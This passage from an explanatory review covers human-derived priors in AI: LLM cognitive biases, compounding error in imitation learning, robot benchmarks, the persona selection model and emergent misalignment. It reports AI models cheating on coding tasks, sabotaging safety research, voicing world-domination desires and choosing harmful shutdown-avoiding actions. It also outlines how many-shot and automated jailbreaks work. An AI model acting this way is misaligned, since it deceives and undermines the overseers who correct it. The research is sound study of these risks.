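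Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, gave conflicting results. The models in that study showed almost no anchoring when estimating the number of African countries, often because they gave the correct figure, 54. But Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found strong anchoring in managerial decisions. In a typical example from the benchmark behind those questions, the model must say whether a manager intends to allocate more than 74% of something before saying how much to allocate. Such a question has no correct answer to remember. Both results fit the Bayesian account, in which irrelevant context has more influence when the model has little firm evidence of its own.

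Kraishan tested seven models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in every model, but with five questions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, where the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. The models may have overcorrected after learning from texts that warn against these biases, but the experiment did not test this.

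More thinking did not reliably reduce the biases, but the amount of thinking varied only over a narrow range. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per question whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions. Five questions are too few to rule out chance, but the instruction is easy to try.

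### Pre-training or fine-tuning as the source

Human habits could enter a model in pre-training, or through the human demonstrations in fine-tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found biases in fine-tuned models but did not establish where they came from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of the two stages by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every run with three random seeds and measured 32 biases.

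To test whether the biases came from pre-training or fine-tuning, the researchers grouped models by base model and then by fine-tuning data. They compared the groupings using a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base model clearly mattered more, although even the groups based on it overlapped a lot.

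The biases appeared only after fine-tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a bias in the human direction, one measure of belief bias was close to zero in both base models. After the usual fine-tuning, it rose to 0.50 in T5 and fell to −0.32 in OLMo. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most models kept the direction typical of their base. This suggests that pre-training leaves a tendency that fine-tuning makes visible. Base models may score near zero partly because they are bad at following test instructions.

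T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so comparing them cannot show that the text alone caused the pattern. The conclusion is more convincing because the same pattern appeared with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike. All four models are old by current standards, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which could change or remove biases that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place.

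### When human priors help

*CogBias* (2026) describes the standard view in psychology that people's mental shortcuts are generally useful but produce predictable errors. On one account, the errors appear when people use a shortcut outside the conditions that suit it. The same reasoning applies to a model's preference for likely text.

Favouring likely text can help when the input is unclear. Suppose the sentence about the bridge comes from a scanned page, and its last letter is smudged. The shape of the smudge favours "owl" over "own" by 3 to 1, but ordinary text favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. If the page is ordinary writing, a model that chooses "own" will be wrong only about three times in 1,003. A model that judged the letter by its shape alone would choose "owl" and nearly always be wrong. McCoy and colleagues also note that favouring likely text is useful when it leads a model to correct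 typing errors.

Human text also helps with questions that nobody has asked before. There may be no written advice on taking a cello down a river by canoe, but people have written plenty about canoes, waterproof bags and fragile instruments. A model that assumes the cello must stay dry and the canoe might capsize is relying on what people usually take for granted, and is probably right. It needs some assumptions anyway, by the No Free Lunch argument, and ones drawn from human experience are much better than arbitrary ones.

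The same assumptions mislead when a question resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail that changes the answer, as in the altered riddles. They also mislead when people are usually wrong, or when the right answer is a discovery nobody has written down yet. The harm depends on how often such cases occur, as it does for image models that rely on the background.

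## Why copying human actions can fail in states the humans never visited

A language model that gets one question wrong can still answer an unrelated question correctly. A robot's mistake can affect its later choices, because each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. Many robots learn their policies by behaviour cloning from human demonstrations, so their training covers only situations that the human demonstrators reached. In use, the robot's own actions determine which situations it encounters, and those actions can cause a distribution shift.

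Suppose careful drivers record many hours of driving in the middle of a lane. The recordings will contain few examples of a car halfway over the line. If a policy trained on these recordings steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position the drivers rarely reached. The policy has had little training there, so it is more likely to make another error, which may take the car further out. Researchers call this compounding error.

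### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Take a task with $T$ steps, where each wrong action costs 1. In states that the human visited, the policy makes an error with probability $\epsilon$. Assume that it never recovers from its first error, so every later action is wrong too. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, which is about $t\epsilon$ when this number is small. Adding up the steps gives the expected cost:

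$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ at each step and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of $T = 100$ steps is about 5. With 200 steps it is nearly four times as high, because a longer task gives the policy more chances to err and leaves more steps after the error. If the policy instead recovered after one step, the expected number would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

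Testing on held-out demonstrations can't distinguish these two cases, because the demonstrations contain only states that the human reached, and the policy is 99.9% accurate on those states in both cases.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a general version of this result. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

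$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance of leaving the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$, and leaving it adds at most $T$ to the total loss, so the expected added loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$. The example above reaches about half of this bound, so any general guarantee for a fixed $\epsilon$ must grow quadratically with $T$.

### Asking the human about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a policy on human demonstrations and lets it run. The human then labels each state the policy reached with the right action. The developer adds these labelled states to the original data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process. In the driving example, the second dataset would include a car halfway over the line, labelled with the steering that brings it back.

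To see why this helps, let $\epsilon$ now be the error probability in states that the learner itself visits. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner makes about $T\epsilon$ errors, each adding at most $u$, so

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can correct any mistake at once, $u$ is about 1, and the extra cost over 100 steps is again 0.1.

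DAgger makes errors rare in the states the learner itself reaches. A new policy may reach states that no earlier policy did and act badly there, but those states are then added to the training data. Because each policy is the best fit to all the data so far, new policies cannot keep acting badly in new states indefinitely. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost that grows linearly with $T$, provided $u$ does not grow with $T$.

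That condition fails when mistakes are irreversible. After a car has gone over a cliff, for example, knowing what a good driver would do next doesn't help, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. DAgger also needs a human to label the new states, which takes time and may be dangerous if the human has to drive in them. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game, where a human expert gave the labels, and in *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program did.

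### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also fail because it has learned to predict human actions from cues that don't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

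The rule "brake if the dashboard brake light is already on" can fit the demonstrations very well. Suppose 1,000 video frames contain five periods of braking, each 20 frames long. The rule is wrong only at the start and end of each period, so it is right on 990 frames. But when the policy controls the car, the light starts off, so the policy never brakes. If the dashboard were hidden, the policy would have to use something else, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

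*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. The light is a shortcut, like the backgrounds in bird photographs, but here the correlation breaks when the policy takes over from the human, even if the policy stays in the same place.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, a small number on the screen showed the last move. The policy trained with this number predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy trained without it, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

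They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks with the same architecture learned from overhead images, one of them with a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
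| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that had predicted the demonstrations less well drove better on all three measures, although interventions and collisions varied a lot. Past positions are useful to a driver, but they also show what the driver was just doing, and predicting that the driver will keep doing it is usually right.

To find which inputs actually caused the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it could act on any subset of the inputs. They then ran it with different subsets and looked for those that earned the most reward. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions. This required far fewer questions than DAgger, because the answers only had to rule out wrong subsets. Both versions need information beyond the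 recorded demonstrations, either rewards or further answers from the expert.

### Whether long tasks must be harder to copy

The quadratic bound treats the error probability per step as fixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that this can be too pessimistic, because longer demonstrations also give the learner more chances to detect that a policy is wrong. They analyse behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss used to pre-train language models.

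Their proof considers the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a whole run. Until the first disagreement, the two visit the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. Low error on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's own. For $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the reward lost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

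$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most about 8.5% of $R$, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ equals the number of steps, so the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically.

The result depends on several conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates, which may not be the case if the human uses information that the robot's cameras miss. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of steps. The expert must also always take the same action in the same state. If the expert acts partly at random, as people often seem to, quadratic growth can return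 in tasks that give rewards at every step.

Under these conditions, DAgger cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general, though it may for particular kinds of policy. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game *BeamRider*, Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies did not fall further behind the expert on longer tasks, after adjusting for the scale of the rewards. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these tests did not show how inconsistent human demonstrators would affect the results.

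The proof also assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly. This is realistic for a chess move or a word, but a learner will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly, because the angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small differences can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away by themselves.

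They construct a family of problems in which a learner can get the average error on the expert's states down to about $\epsilon_n$ from $n$ demonstrations. For any learner that produces a simple policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost over $H$ steps of at least

$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can change. Going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the first term by about 130, until the cost reaches the ceiling set by the second. A "simple" policy here is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness in every state, if it adds any.

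The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other system unstable. Both systems are stable without corrections, but a learner that made none would not be imitating either expert. Any simple policy the learner chooses will amplify its own errors in at least one of the systems. This is the general problem of underdetermined training data, except that here the error from a wrong guess grows with every step.

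The result need not hold for more complicated policies. One method is action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions and carries them all out before it uses new observations. The robot then reacts less often to the results of its own errors, which gives a stable system time to dampen them. In simulations of one of the difficult systems, plain cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning is enough when the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. However, if the system is unstable, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for any method that uses only demonstrations.

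The two papers are compatible. Foster and colleagues give an upper limit on error for learners that can match the expert's choices, while Simchowitz and colleagues prove that bad cases exist for learners that can't. The walking task had continuous actions but showed no such growth in error, so the bad cases don't arise in every robot task.

### Robots that repeat what they did in training

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot models that act on camera images and instructions. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks match the training tasks except for tiny changes in where objects start. When they moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, the success rate fell to zero in many cases.

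In these failures, models seem to replay recorded movements. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a model picked up a can of soup that the researchers had put where the dressing had usually been. When they removed the bottle and left nothing in its place, the model still closed its gripper there. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove failed when told to do both in one instruction.

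Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for four models:

| | Original | Camera moved | Robot arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
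| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

The column for the arm's starting position is the most relevant to compounding error, because a small mistake also leaves the arm in an unusual position. The other changes don't result from the policy's actions and would cause problems even for a policy that never made a mistake.

OpenVLA-OFT's good score on reworded instructions is misleading, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model's success rate dropped almost to zero, and it tended to fetch the original object. In training, the scene had been enough to identify the task, so training did little to make the model use the instructions.

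Extra input helped OpenVLA-OFT, which normally has a camera on the robot's wrist as well as one that views the whole scene. When the scene camera was moved, a version without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the normal version. The wrist camera shows where the gripper is relative to the object, which stays useful after the change, whereas the brake light mostly shows what the driver has already decided.

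Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. With a moved camera, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting position for the arm, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% on the starting-position test for a later method. This method describes movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, rather than in fixed room coordinates, so similar movements have similar descriptions even from different starting points. This suggests that the form of the output can matter more than additional varied data, although the two models also differ in other ways.

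### New homes and new tools

The strongest results from 2026 show that robots trained on human behaviour can do much better than this in unfamiliar places. In September, the American company Figure tested Helix 2.5, a control model for its humanoid robot, on tidying away toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), all the test objects were new to the robot, the model stayed the same from home to home, and any safety intervention by a human counted as a failure.

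The robot completed 56% of the trials. Figure also trained a model with the same architecture and task data, but without pre-training on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. That model completed only 9%. Because pre-training was the only difference, this is good evidence that broad human data made the policy more robust. The comparison does not show whether the benefit came from seeing more kinds of homes and objects, more ways of moving, or more recoveries from mistakes.

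Partial success did not count, which makes long tasks hard even when errors don't compound. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would clear the whole room in only about 56% of attempts. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports Figure's claim that its robot could recover from some mistakes without help. But Figure also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

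Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that let a robot fold laundry even though the training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry. The company calls this an early sign that the model can recombine skills from different tasks, which the models in *LIBERO-PRO* failed to do with the bowl and the stove.

Generalist, another robotics company, taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, attributes such behaviour to the repetitions, mistakes and recoveries that occur naturally in large amounts of human data. If that is right, the recordings supply some of the guidance that DAgger has to get from an expert, because people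 who make mistakes and correct them show what to do in states that a perfect demonstration would never reach.

*MotorMind* (2026) says that the range of actions in the training data still limits robot models, and that a new setting or type of robot often requires new demonstrations and more fine-tuning.

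## Human characters as a guide for language models in new situations

A demonstration of an action is also evidence about the kind of person who would act that way. Language models are trained on text by and about many kinds of people, so fine-tuning a model on one kind of answer may also give it other traits of people who would answer that way. If so, human characters help determine what the model does in situations the fine-tuning examples didn't cover.

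### The persona selection model

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this idea into a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting many earlier writers with its main parts. The theory begins with pre-training. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To predict such a story well, a model needs some internal record of what each character knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah call a character that a model can produce in this way a persona.

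A base model can already work as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, it predicts the assistant's next line. According to the theory, the model still does this after later training, but the training changes the assistant's character, mainly by selecting and refining one of the characters the model learned in pre-training.

We can therefore predict how training on an example will affect the assistant on unfamiliar inputs by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. The training should make the assistant more like that character everywhere, including on subjects unrelated to the example.

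*The persona selection model* allows some exceptions. Later training can add skills that no character in the pre-training text had, such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools. This training also produces a range of possible assistants rather than one fixed assistant, and the conversation so far narrows that range. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, contain a long series of invented exchanges in which the assistant obeys harmful requests. On this theory, they work because each exchange is further evidence that the assistant is one that obeys such requests.

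### An example with odds

The theory treats training examples as evidence in roughly the sense of Bayes' rule. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds that the assistant is a careless programmer rather than a careful one are 1 to 999. Suppose also that a careless programmer is twice as likely to write a certain kind of insecure code. Each training example with such code then doubles the odds, and after $n$ examples they are

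$$\frac{1}{999} \times 2^n$$

Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even. Twenty examples bring them to about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the careless programmer. Real training follows Bayes' rule only approximately at best. The odds would also shift more slowly if the examples resembled one another, because each would add less new evidence.

Now suppose that the user in every example asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. A careful programmer would be just as likely to supply it as a careless one, so the ratio is 1 instead of 2. The odds stay at 1 to 999 however many examples there are.

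Developers use this second case as a remedy called inoculation prompting. They keep the undesirable answers in the training data but change the prompts so that the user requests them. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code in this way do not become broadly harmful. Anthropic's short summary of the theory, *The persona selection model*, describes a related case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed that desire. The summary compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

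### Insecure code and harmful answers

The theory's best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, whose team found the effect, includes examples of models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and invited Hitler's cabinet to a dinner party of historical figures.

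The control experiments matter most for the theory. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on what the flawed code implied about its writer as well as on the flaws themselves, as in the example with odds.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

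GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on any of the sets of correct ones. After training on bad car advice, for example, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned about as easily, so the effect cannot depend on undoing that training.

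The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, on either secure code or good health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. Health advice could correct a model trained on bad code, which fits the idea that a shared character influences its behavior in both areas. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so part of what the original model had learned was apparently a narrow habit that did not depend on the character.

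### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Later in 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that the same kind of spread can occur without any harmful data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on just 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the nineteenth century. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Similarly, training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia led to answers that seemed to come from Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

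Their explanation compares three hypotheses about the assistant. It might be modern ($H_m$), it might belong to the nineteenth century ($H_{19}$), or it might be modern except when someone asks about birds ($H_b$). If $D$ is the fine-tuning data, then

$$P(D \mid H_{19}) \gg P(D \mid H_m), \qquad P(D \mid H_{19}) \approx P(D \mid H_b)$$

A modern speaker would almost never give only archaic names, so the data are strong evidence against $H_m$. But $H_{19}$ and $H_b$ predict the same answers about birds, so the choice between them depends on the learner's prior.

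Betley and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes $H_{19}$ the simpler choice. GPT-4.1 had trained on many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, and probably on none by people who sound nineteenth-century only when naming birds. This fits the argument that what counts as simple depends on what a learner already knows. A related study of models trained on bad medical advice offers some support. It found that narrow misbehaviour needed larger weight changes than broad misbehaviour to fit the training data equally well. But nobody has run that test on the bird names, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they explained the result after seeing it and cannot generally predict how a model will extend what it learns from a new dataset.

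### Finding the characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the network should contain signs of that character before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pre-training text and obtained 2.1 million features.

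They then ran the 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad data and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they added each feature's direction to the model's activity, a method called steering. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

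The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. The rise in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the comparison from the others.

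Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. The features had different effects, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than increase a single evil trait. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did lead to factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction.

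Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The theory predicts this kind of source, but the matches do not prove that a model trained without such documents would be immune to emergent misalignment.

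The method is somewhat biased towards the theory, because an autoencoder trained on pre-training text is good at finding features that pre-training created and may miss ones that fine-tuning added. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to searching only under a streetlight. The steering experiments still show that features from pre-training can control the new behaviour, even if other causes contribute.

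In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to simulate characters and keep them distinct and consistent. They measure this by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values in various roles, then comparing how much the answers vary between roles and within each role. If fine-tuning only selects a villain, the model should still be able to play a saint when asked, but if the ability itself has deteriorated, it should play both roles badly. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might drift towards a villain and also become worse at playing any character.

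### Where the assistant stands among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the network's activity over the answers that fitted the role, which gave one point in a space of possible activity.

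The roles varied most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The models' default assistant was close to the evaluators and consultants. The researchers defined an "assistant axis" as the average activity of the default assistant minus the average over all fully acted roles.

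Steering models away from the assistant along this axis made them more readily take on another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before the assistant did by taking it from the finished versions of two models and using it to steer their base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. This is good evidence that the assistant builds on helpful human characters from pre-training. Its knowledge that it is an AI seems to have been added later.

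*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content equally well from the internal activity of base models and their fine-tuned versions, although fine-tuning had rearranged how the networks encoded it.

Later training holds a model to the assistant character only loosely. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. How close they were depended mostly on the latest user message. Drift did not always cause harm, because angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but models that stayed near the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

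The researchers could limit the drift by setting a minimum $\tau$ for the activity along the axis. If $h$ is the activity at some layer and $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the current value is 3, the method adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the value is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the method at several layers cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A model's default character therefore makes it more robust, but an emotional conversation can weaken that character even when no one intends an attack.

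### Base models as better imitators of people

If pre-training supplies many characters and later training concentrates on one, base models should imitate a variety of people better than assistants do. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe what a speaker says next as a mixture:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

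Here $u$ is the next message, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is everything about the speaker that the text does not state, such as mood and goals. A base model learns to cover the whole range of $z$, while an assistant has learned to keep a consistent voice, which removes most of that range.

They compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions on five collections of real conversations. Each model wrote the human's next message. On three of the collections, they scored how closely the models' messages as a group resembled the real ones, with 1 meaning the two groups were indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the fine-tuned ones scored substantially lower.

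In a travel-planning task, for example, the simulated user had a private list of wishes. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the human and the base model both gave a short, polite reply. The fine-tuned model immediately asked for outdoor seating and COVID-careful places. On average, fine-tuned models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

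Base models sometimes wandered off the subject, and one fine-tuned model matched people better than its base model did on a test of how users move between requests and answers. The best results came from having the base model write several candidate messages and a fine-tuned model choose one without editing it.

These findings support the first half of the theory, that a base model contains many speakers. They are weaker evidence for the second half, because later training clearly narrows the range of speakers but could do so either by selecting one of them or by building something new.

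### Stories about AI as training data

A character's reputation might also shape an assistant's behavior. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If models can learn behavior from descriptions, as they do from examples, what people write about AI could affect how AI assistants behave.

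*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pre-training versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each. One version used unfiltered data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more used the unfiltered data plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

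The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The harmful action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had based the added documents on some of the scenarios and kept the others separate. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action:

| Pre-training data | Scenarios behind the documents | Separate scenarios |
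|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios the documents did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to those scenarios. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 51% might partly reflect a model with no clear preference.

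All four versions then received the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained with ordinary data. But the model trained with bad examples was also less harmful than the one trained with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. Other ways of adding the bad documents did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

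The theory correctly predicted the effect of good examples, and Anthropic's researchers recommend adding such role models to training data. But its simplest version was wrong about the effect of bad examples after further training. The tests also gave multiple-choice questions to fairly small models, so they measured what a model predicts an AI would choose, which may differ from what a capable assistant does when it can act.

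### Behaviour that fits no character

Language models also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and they answer altered versions of famous riddles as if they were the originals. Marks and colleagues reply that a character can be human-like even when the model portraying it is not fully competent. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the right temperature. Neither possibility shows that the author has stopped writing a character. The text would be evidence against the theory only if it served a purpose other than portraying a character, such as sending readers a coded message.

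This reply works well for counting letters, which the model may be unable to do, but less well for self-contradiction. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its thinking, answered that the sum was incorrect, and then corrected itself, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned two incompatible things about the assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. An ordinary bias towards the word "no" would explain the error equally well without involving a character.

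Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests. No plausible character would become more willing to help after reading a jumble of words and punctuation. Marks and colleagues compare these strings to a drug that impairs the author of a story. They add that the search looks for strings that make the answer begin with an agreement such as "Sure". Once a character has agreed, it will most likely go on to help. The theory can therefore explain why the model helps after agreeing, but it has to treat the agreement itself as a malfunction.

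### Whether something else stands behind the character

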